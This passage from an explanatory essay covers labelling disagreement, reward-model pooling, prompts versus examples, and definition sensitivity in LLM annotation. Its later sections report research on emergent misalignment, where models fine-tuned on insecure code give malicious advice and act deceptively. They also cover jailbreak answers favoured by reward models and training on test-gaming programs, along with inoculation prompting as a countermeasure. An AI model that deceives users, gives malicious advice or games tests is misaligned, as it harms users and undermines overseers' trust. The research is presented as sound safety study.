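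A series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements tests such systems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which used four collections of text. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, the answers of individual labellers, or both. The three systems that predicted distributions best did so by first predicting each labeller's answers. The winning team gave a language model as many of a labeller's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. It found that these examples helped a great deal, but that details such as the labeller's age and gender hardly helped.

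Predicting individual labellers' answers proved hard when there were many labellers. In one collection, 506 labellers judged whether replies on social media were ironic. Always giving the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the winning system, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. In a collection with only four labellers, the best system cut the error from 34.5% to 12.4%, though the leading systems also used the labellers' written explanations. Every labeller in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these methods would predict the answers of new labellers.

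### Perspectivism and the need to act

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* for keeping labellers' disagreement as a matter of principle. In the weak form of their "data perspectivism", a team gathers many views of each item but may still combine them into one label. In the strong form, the team keeps all the labels through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to include one copy of each item for every label it received.

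The proposal to keep each labeller's answers also applies beyond matters of taste. Specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer agreed with a kappa of only 0.25, and readers looking for signs of reduced blood flow in recordings of brain activity reached 0.29. In such fields the real experts may be in the minority, so a majority vote can discard the best answers. Keeping the individual labels lets a team look for groups of labellers who answer alike and investigate why.

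The usual objection is that a deployed system must still act. A cat flap opens or stays shut, and a forum deletes a comment or leaves it up, however well its model represents the range of opinion. Perspectivists can accept this and still ask teams to wait until the decision to combine labellers' views, so that people can see how it is done. If 40% of labellers find a comment insulting, the forum can delete it by setting the threshold at 30% or leave it up by setting the threshold at 50%. It can also give more weight to labellers from the group that the comment is about. Majority vote is one of these options, with the threshold at 50% and every labeller counted equally.

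More seriously, strong perspectivism preserves labellers' slips and ignorance along with their real differences of view. If a labeller mistakes a heron for a crane, there is no need to preserve that opinion. A company that makes cat flaps doesn't need a distribution of opinions about foxes either, because it knows what its flap is for. The approach suits questions on which people would still disagree after reading good guidelines and seeing all the evidence.

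### ImageNet after repeated relabelling

ImageNet, whose scores researchers have quoted for over a decade, shows several causes of disagreement. Each photograph in its validation set has one label from a list of 1,000, and the workers who confirmed or rejected a proposed class didn't know what the other classes were. A worker shown a school bus labelled "passenger car" could reasonably confirm that label.

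Three studies from 2020 and 2021 established the main problems, using the models of that time. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to name every object in each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and pick the main one. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In nearly a third of those, most people chose a different main object from the one in the official label. Models scored over 10 percentage points lower on photographs with several objects, mostly because only one answer counted as correct. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the picture.

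Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in the same year, allowing several labels per picture. They could then work out how often a model would match the official label if it recognised everything but couldn't tell which valid label ImageNet had chosen. For "desktop computer", which usually appears with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, such a model would match about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched 71% of the time because they had also learned which labels ImageNet's labelling process tended to choose. Gains on the old labels also carried over less to the new ones among better models. A one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

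Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag 5,440 suspicious labels and showed each to five workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, which gave 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the set. Only about half of these (1,428) were plain mistakes with an obvious correction, where most workers agreed on a single replacement. For another 597, most workers saw both the old label's object and the suggested one. The rest had no agreed answer or fitted neither label.

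Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models. But on just the mislabelled pictures, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if such pictures became 6% more common, the small network ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

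By 2026 both the models and the labels had changed. In the most thorough relabelling so far, Volkov and colleagues used trained labellers and found that 3.8% of the pictures contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The table leaves these out. Its last column covers 2,763 pictures whose single new label conflicts with the old one.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where the old label was wrong |
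|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| EffNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The top two models keep their places. In the middle, EffNetV2 falls from third to fifth and SigLIP2 rises from sixth to fourth. The last column almost reverses the ranking, with the best model overall last and the worst first. This agrees with the earlier finding that models can score well partly by learning a dataset's mistakes. GPT-5.4 and the SigLIP models did not learn mainly from ImageNet's labels, so they had less opportunity to learn its mistakes. Some of their advantage may instead arise because the new labellers saw suggestions from a model of the same type as SigLIP, which may have influenced their answers.

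The relabelling studies also produced different results. The share of pictures with more than one valid label is 14.9% according to Beyer and colleagues, 21.6% in the data from Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% according to Volkov and colleagues, who at first asked their labellers to mark everything they could find. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two complete relabellings and found that they agree for only 86% of pictures on whether the original label is right.

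Guo also shows that label errors now do most harm in the harder tests that researchers build as models improve. These tests keep the pictures that models get wrong, but a model can also be marked wrong because the label is wrong. Of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which is what the makers of a hard test want. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built from such failures, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct answer on the list.

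Human checking can prevent this. For ImageNet-A, another test built from model failures, people selected clear pictures afterwards, and its error rate of about 10% is no higher than ImageNet's. The effect on published results is also smaller than one might expect from the error rates. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard using corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Changes of this size matter to a team choosing between two models a point apart, but they don't alter the broad history of progress on ImageNet.

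### Which answer is better?

Developers of language models also use comparisons as labels. A labeller reads two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a formula known as Bradley–Terry. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a is

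e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Training minimises cross-entropy, so for a single pair the best prediction is again the share of labellers who chose a. If 70% did, the scores should differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference doesn't reliably measure how much better a is, because it would be the same if everyone found the answers nearly equal and wavered between them, or if 70% slightly preferred a while 30% found it disastrous.

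*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who the labeller is or what they were trying to judge. It proves that when a model learns from pooled choices among more than two answers, its scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared.

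Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, and labellers rank three possible responses: full instructions, a general explanation that suggests a locksmith, and a refusal. Sixty per cent of the labellers care most about helpfulness and rank the responses in that order. The other 40 per cent worry about burglars and rank the explanation first, the refusal second and the instructions last.

| Answer | Against the instructions | Against the explanation | Against the refusal | Average |
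|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| General explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The explanation gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to a refusal, even though 60% of labellers prefer the instructions to either alternative. If the developers had left refusals out of the comparisons, the instructions would have won by 60% to 40%. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which third answer was in the data.

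Labellers who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% falsely ranked the explanation below the refusal, the explanation's average would drop to 40% and the instructions would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect this with a long-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

Pooling is harmless under conditions much like those for random slips. If the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, the learned order matches the order of average value to the labellers. Otherwise the two orders may differ. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant to help American students apply to university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of students lose one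 unit of value when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain twenty. Mentioning it gains students 3.2 units on average, but four in five prefer the answer that leaves it out.

More data would not help, because a choice between two answers records which one a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such choices to rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons. A rule that counted strength of feeling would give extreme preferences more weight, which the researchers note could also be dangerous.

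They also tested pooled labels on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some labellers had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful, but a reward model trained on all the labels gets no information about which criterion each labeller used. The researchers had their reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary request. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

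As a remedy, the researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. An answer that is very helpful and very harmful gets a wide range, because labellers with different aims would judge it differently. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the share of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The reward models date from 2023, and the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

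If the developers have recorded which question each labeller answered, it is simpler to train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and decide openly how to combine the two. The range of scores is more useful when no such record could exist, for instance because labellers were all told to choose the "better" answer but interpreted "better" differently.

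## Examples and written instructions in language models

The image classifiers described so far receive only pixels and labels, so a team that wants its classifier to reject lions has to label pictures of lions and train the network on them. With a language model, the team can state the rule in a sentence. Many current models take pictures as well as text, so the cat-flap company could send one of them each picture with the instruction "Answer 'cat' only if you see a living house cat and no other animal", and get usable answers without labelling anything.

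The model has already learned from an enormous number of examples what people call a cat, so the instruction, like guidelines for human labellers, only has to settle the doubtful cases. But if the company means something different by "cat", the model may still apply the meaning it learned.

### Prompts, examples in prompts and fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The actual next piece is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then train the model on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's choices between responses, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. The model therefore learns even to follow written instructions from examples.

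The company can give such a model its task in three ways.

| Method | What the company supplies | Do the model's parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | A sentence defining "cat" | No |
| Examples in a prompt | Six pictures with their answers, then a new picture | No |
| Fine-tuning | Several thousand labelled pictures | Yes |

A prompt is whatever the model receives before it answers. In-context learning is researchers' term for a model working out a task from solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning repeats the training step described near the start, beginning from the model's existing parameters. A prompt has no effect once the user removes it, whereas fine-tuning can affect every later answer, including answers on unrelated subjects.

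### How many examples a prompt is worth

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), Le Scao and Rush measured how many labelled examples a written prompt is worth. They fine-tuned language models on the same labelled examples in two ways. The first used a new output layer that learned to turn the model's internal numbers into a category. The second added a prompt in ordinary language to each input, and the model answered with a word.

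They then plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and measured the horizontal distance between the two curves. If the prompted model reaches 75% accuracy with 100 examples and the other model needs 400 to match it, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. On average, across the accuracy levels that both curves reached, the prompt was worth hundreds of examples on most tasks. The exception was WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

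The prompt probably helped by connecting the task to something the model could already do, whereas the new output layer had to learn that connection from the labels. The prompt's benefit therefore doesn't mean that a sentence contains as much information as hundreds of labels.

Labelled examples in a prompt can also tell a language model what to do. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in such prompts with random ones and found that accuracy often barely fell. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format and the possible answers. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, but large ones followed the flipped labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research similarly, noting that random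 labels sometimes do little harm but that models can also learn new pairings of inputs and labels from a prompt.

The two findings are compatible. With two categories, half the random labels are correct by chance, and the wrong ones don't fit any other rule consistently, so the model has nothing better to use than the ordinary meaning of the words. Flipped labels do consistently fit a different rule. Both experiments used models that are several generations old.

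### Whether examples and instructions have the same effect inside a model

A prompt with the pairs Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago and a prompt that says "Map a country to its capital city" should both lead a model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the model gets there by the same route. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For examples, the method has four steps:

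1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record each head's average output.
2. Run it again with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer define the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Add up the averages for the 20 heads that help most.

The sum is a function vector. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model do the task with no instruction or examples in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions, using irrelevant text in place of the shuffled examples. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on questions given without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

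The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions were mostly different. They had seven heads in common in models with 3 billion parameters and only four in models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger change rather than from extra information.

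Examples also seem to be a more basic way than instructions to tell a model what to do. Function vectors from examples worked in models that had only learned to predict text, while those from instructions worked much better after further training on responses and preferences.

Davidson and colleagues tested about 50 simple tasks on small models, and they point out that another method might still find a representation common to examples and instructions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that a record of which task the model is doing persists through the prompt, but a representation that can transfer the task to another prompt appears only at certain key points in the text.

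The practical advice for prompt writers is to include both a rule and some examples. This leaves open what a model will do when the rule, the examples and the label's name imply different answers.

### Exchanging one definition for another

Social scientists increasingly use language models as labellers. They put a definition of "protest" or "terrorism" into the prompt and treat the model's labels as following that definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the definition affects the labels.

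The experiment used six concepts and 25 definitions from published datasets and studies, with five definitions for protest and four for each of the other concepts. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled every text for a concept under each of its definitions, answering "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". Apart from the definition, the prompt instructions stayed the same. There were 3,249 texts for protest, 1,659 for assassination, which were used again for terrorism, and 600 for each of the other three concepts.

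Any rewording may change a few labels, so the team also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice without changing the rules. Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two competing definitions, averaged over all the pairs. The paraphrase floor is the same measure for two wordings of one definition. Each cell below gives the sensitivity and then the floor.

| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
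|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% / 11.7% | 40.3% / 15.2% | 48.6% / 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% / 7.6% | 30.4% / 11.8% | 21.0% / 11.8% |
| Fake news | 17.2% / 9.7% | 14.3% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 22.2% |

In all 18 cases, changing the definition's meaning altered more labels than only rewording it. Changes in meaning altered between 2.9% and 61.0% of labels, which was 1.8 to 7.0 times the share altered by rewording.

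Individual cases suggest that the models were applying the rules. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school calling for a school board member to resign. All three models included it under a definition that requires three participants and excluded it under one that requires 50, giving the minimum of 50 as the reason. In another text, nurses picket a hospital at the start of a strike. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included such pickets in its 2021 definition but not in its 2024 revision, and the models' labels changed to match. Across all the protest texts, 264 of Gemma's labels changed from "include" to "exclude" under the revision, and only 10 changed the other way.

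The definition of a protest can greatly change the total. Gemma classified 9.1% of the texts as protests under the strictest definition and 68.6% under the broadest. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported number of protests without knowing the definition used.

The differences between concepts in the table partly reflect how Mamaev and colleagues chose the texts. They deliberately included borderline protests and assassinations, which raises the sensitivity for those concepts and for terrorism. They drew the hate-speech texts at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. Few labels could therefore change between definitions, so the low sensitivity for hate speech doesn't show that the definitions agree.

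The team also had no correct labels to compare with, so a changed label isn't necessarily a better one. Two of the definitions do allow a check, because the narrower definition of assassination differs from the broader one only in requiring that the target die. Every text that a model labels as assassination under the narrower definition should therefore get the same label under the broader one. Between 90.4% and 95.5% did, depending on the model.

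### Why the 61.0% figure needs care

The highest figure comes from Sonnet's labels for fake news, but it is almost no evidence of how the definitions apply to individual texts. The texts are single-sentence claims that leave out facts some of the definitions require, such as how the news outlet works. Sonnet also received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label, so the 600 texts were effectively 12 observations.

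The published description is enough to rebuild the figure, ignoring a few stray labels.

| Source of the definition | Batches labelled "exclude" | Batches labelled "indeterminate" |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow | 12 | 0 |
| Lazer and colleagues | 8 | 4 |
| Gelfert | 0 | 12 |
| Zhou and Zafarani | 0 | 12 |

The six pairs of definitions disagree on 4, 12, 12, 8, 8 and 0 batches, a total of 44 out of 72, or 61.1%. The floor of 22.2% depends entirely on the four odd batches in the second row, because both paraphrases of that definition produced "exclude" for all 12. When the researchers reran one of those four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude".

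Without this case, the highest sensitivity is 53.7%, for Gemma on assassination. The main result still holds, since the other 17 comparisons go in the same direction. Sonnet's labels also vary somewhat on assassination, where 12.2% changed in a small re-run with the same prompt, about the same as its paraphrase floor for that concept.

### When the definition contradicts the label's name

Every definition of protest in that study describes something a reasonable person might call a protest. A harder test attaches a definition to the wrong name, so that a model can't follow both the name and the definition.

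In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) studied news reports that a model has to sort into 15 kinds of political action. Under the guidelines, the label for a hunger strike against the security forces is "threaten" if an activist announces it, "protest" if the activist carries it out, and "yield" if the activist ends it after negotiations.

More detailed guidelines improved the models' macro-F1, a score that combines how many cases of a category a model finds with how often its answers for that category are right, averaged over the categories. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.457 with only the names of the labels, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with worked examples and rules for easily confused cases. But reversing only the order of the entries in the fullest guidelines changed 21.2% of the labels on a test subset. Accuracy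 barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the changed labels.

He and colleagues then shuffled the names among the definitions, so that the definition of a protest might appear under "mobilize". Scores against the new pairings fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the prompting method. However, the prompts still used some of the original names in the instructions and in parts of the definitions, so the models had conflicting guidance as well as misleading names. The researchers therefore caution against concluding that the models ignored the definitions in favour of the familiar names.

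Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test and recorded which meaning each answer matched. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten ways of reassigning the names.

| Texts | Matches the definition supplied | Matches the name's original meaning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US news reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
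| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

On all three datasets, more answers matched the original meaning than the supplied definition. The last column shows that most answers in two of the datasets fitted neither meaning, so the definitions weren't always ignored. A smaller test on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also found more matches with the original meaning. Its answers matched the supplied definition 24.5% of the time on each of the first two datasets and never on the third.

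Fine-tuning made a name's original meaning harder to override. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of the three datasets, and scores under the ordinary guidelines improved in all six cases. When the researchers then reassigned the names, answers matching the original meaning were more common than before fine-tuning in each case, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Answers matching the supplied definition became reliably more common in only one case, by 2 points. This is expected, because every training example had paired the name with its old meaning. A company that fine-tunes a model and later revises its guidelines may therefore need to do more than edit the prompt.

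Examples in the prompt had more effect than definitions. When the researchers reassigned every name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral scored between 0.021 and 0.025 against the new assignment. After they relabelled the examples to match, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704.

Part of the reason is that the labels on well-chosen examples nearly reveal the answer. For each new text, the researchers had picked the most similar labelled texts as examples, which raised Mistral's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.548 to 0.774. Giving each new text the most common label among these similar texts, without using a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two datasets where examples helped substantially.

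A written definition is often narrower or broader than the ordinary one without contradicting it. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models the definitions of "toxic" and similar terms from several datasets. They also asked each model what makes content toxic, and measured how closely its answer resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets).

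Adding instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made when given just the name of the task, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. Some of these "mistakes" may have been correct answers that the datasets mislabelled, which a prompt shouldn't change. When given a definition from the wrong dataset, the models adjusted to it, producing too few positive labels if the definition was narrow and too many if it was broad. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a team can't rely on low confidence to detect a wrong definition.

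Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that models use their own meanings for labels particularly in general tasks, and that definitions help more in specialised ones. A written definition may therefore help less with a word as common as "cat". *When F1 Is Not Enough* reports that different models may also make a judgement differently when the guidelines leave it unstated.

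None of these experiments used the strongest current models, which may follow unusual definitions better. A team can avoid the conflict by choosing names that don't carry the wrong meaning. When He and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the names with neutral placeholders, scores stayed at 0.52 or above, far better than with misleading names. For the same reason, the flap's labels should be "open" and "keep shut", whether a model or a person uses them.

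### The same code requested for different reasons

A statement of purpose in a prompt can change how a model labels a case. During fine-tuning, such a statement can also change what the model learns from an example, even if the example's answer stays the same.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models on requests for programming help, paired with answers containing security flaws that the requests had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recount that the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

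Their comparison groups are what connect the experiment with the purpose of a label.

| Request in the training data | Answer in the training data | Broad misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming help | Insecure code | Yes |
| Ordinary programming help | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, for teaching | Insecure code | No, or far less |

The first and last rows both have insecure code as the answer, but the requests differ. An assistant that secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program is harming that person, while one that writes a flawed program for a security class is doing what the teacher asked. Insecure answers to ordinary requests fit at least two rules, "write flawed code" and "act against the user", and some models generalised as if they had learned the second, broader rule. When the request is for teaching material, the insecure answers fit "do what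 the user asks", which the models already did.

*Follow the Gradient* cites later work by Wang and colleagues that offers a reason for the spread. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour converge on a similar internal pattern for misbehaviour in general. This broad pattern is more stable and reaches a lower loss in training than a narrow one that covers only the training task.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects the less successful replications. One study found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes, and another found rates well under 1%. The difference between training on teaching requests and training on ordinary ones is also less clear than it first appeared. In the study with the low rates, models trained on the teaching requests misbehaved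 less than those trained on the ordinary requests, but still significantly more than untouched models. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, neither group consistently misbehaved more than the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour varies from one question to the next, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. The stated purpose can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the model.

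### Inoculation prompting

If a teaching request can limit what a model learns from bad code, developers might add such a request on purpose. Two teams tested this idea at the same time and published papers with the same main title. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers keep the answers in the training data unchanged but add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction after training.

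In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

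The loss may explain this. Suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer a chance of 0.01. The loss is then 4.6, and training adjusts the parameters strongly towards Spanish. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the chance might be 0.9 and the loss only 0.11, so training adjusts them much less towards Spanish. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model still learns to use them.

Several results fit this account. When Tan and colleagues applied the method to insecure code, instructions that described the bad behaviour worked, while a similar instruction that left out the flaws did not. In another test, they taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character who uses capitals.

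The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated it for three training sets, though the models still learned the narrow task. One of those sets contained only harmless, odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues think the teaching requests in the original experiment worked as a kind of inoculation.

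Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used an instruction in the training prompt to counter a shortcut of the kind that image classifiers learn. They fine-tuned a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test reviews the pattern was reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on ambiance, which lowered its accuracy. When the training prompt stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores, the best version recovered most of the lost accuracy. An instruction about food or shoe size did much worse.

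The labels were the same in every version, so one sentence about a quirk in the data partly replaced the new examples that would otherwise be needed. Developers can't give such a sentence to an image classifier trained on cows in fields. Even with a language model, they have to know about a quirk before they can describe it, just as they have to suspect a shortcut before they can collect pictures to rule it out.

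Wichers and colleagues also trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by producing the right output only for the test shown in the question. With two of the four instructions they tried on this data, the model became better at writing correct programs than it had been before training.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Small changes in wording matter. In a mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
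- Longer training may wear the protection away, according to preliminary tests.
- Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when someone asked them to.
- The unwanted behaviour can return. Tan and colleagues found that certain prompts about writing code still brought out broad misbehaviour in the treated models.

Both papers tested only training on fixed examples, and not reinforcement learning.

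### Training on reasons as well as examples

Inoculation adds a short explanation to each example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried giving a model a much longer explanation of the reasons for its behaviour. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document about how Claude should act, which it also uses in training. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

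Like a set of labels, a list of principles leaves unsettled some of the cases its authors didn't think of. Giving the reason for a principle may help with those cases. For example, the rule "Keep the flap shut if another animal is in view" doesn't cover a cat carrying a live mouse, but the reason "the owners don't want other animals in the house" does.

Kutasov and colleagues tested related methods on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). One test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as often happens when a learner has seen only one kind of example. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about the constitution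 and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

Those results show that some training carries over to quite different situations, but Anthropic's researchers don't claim that it usually does. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of the company's interpretability team and wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", with efforts to shape Claude's character often changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
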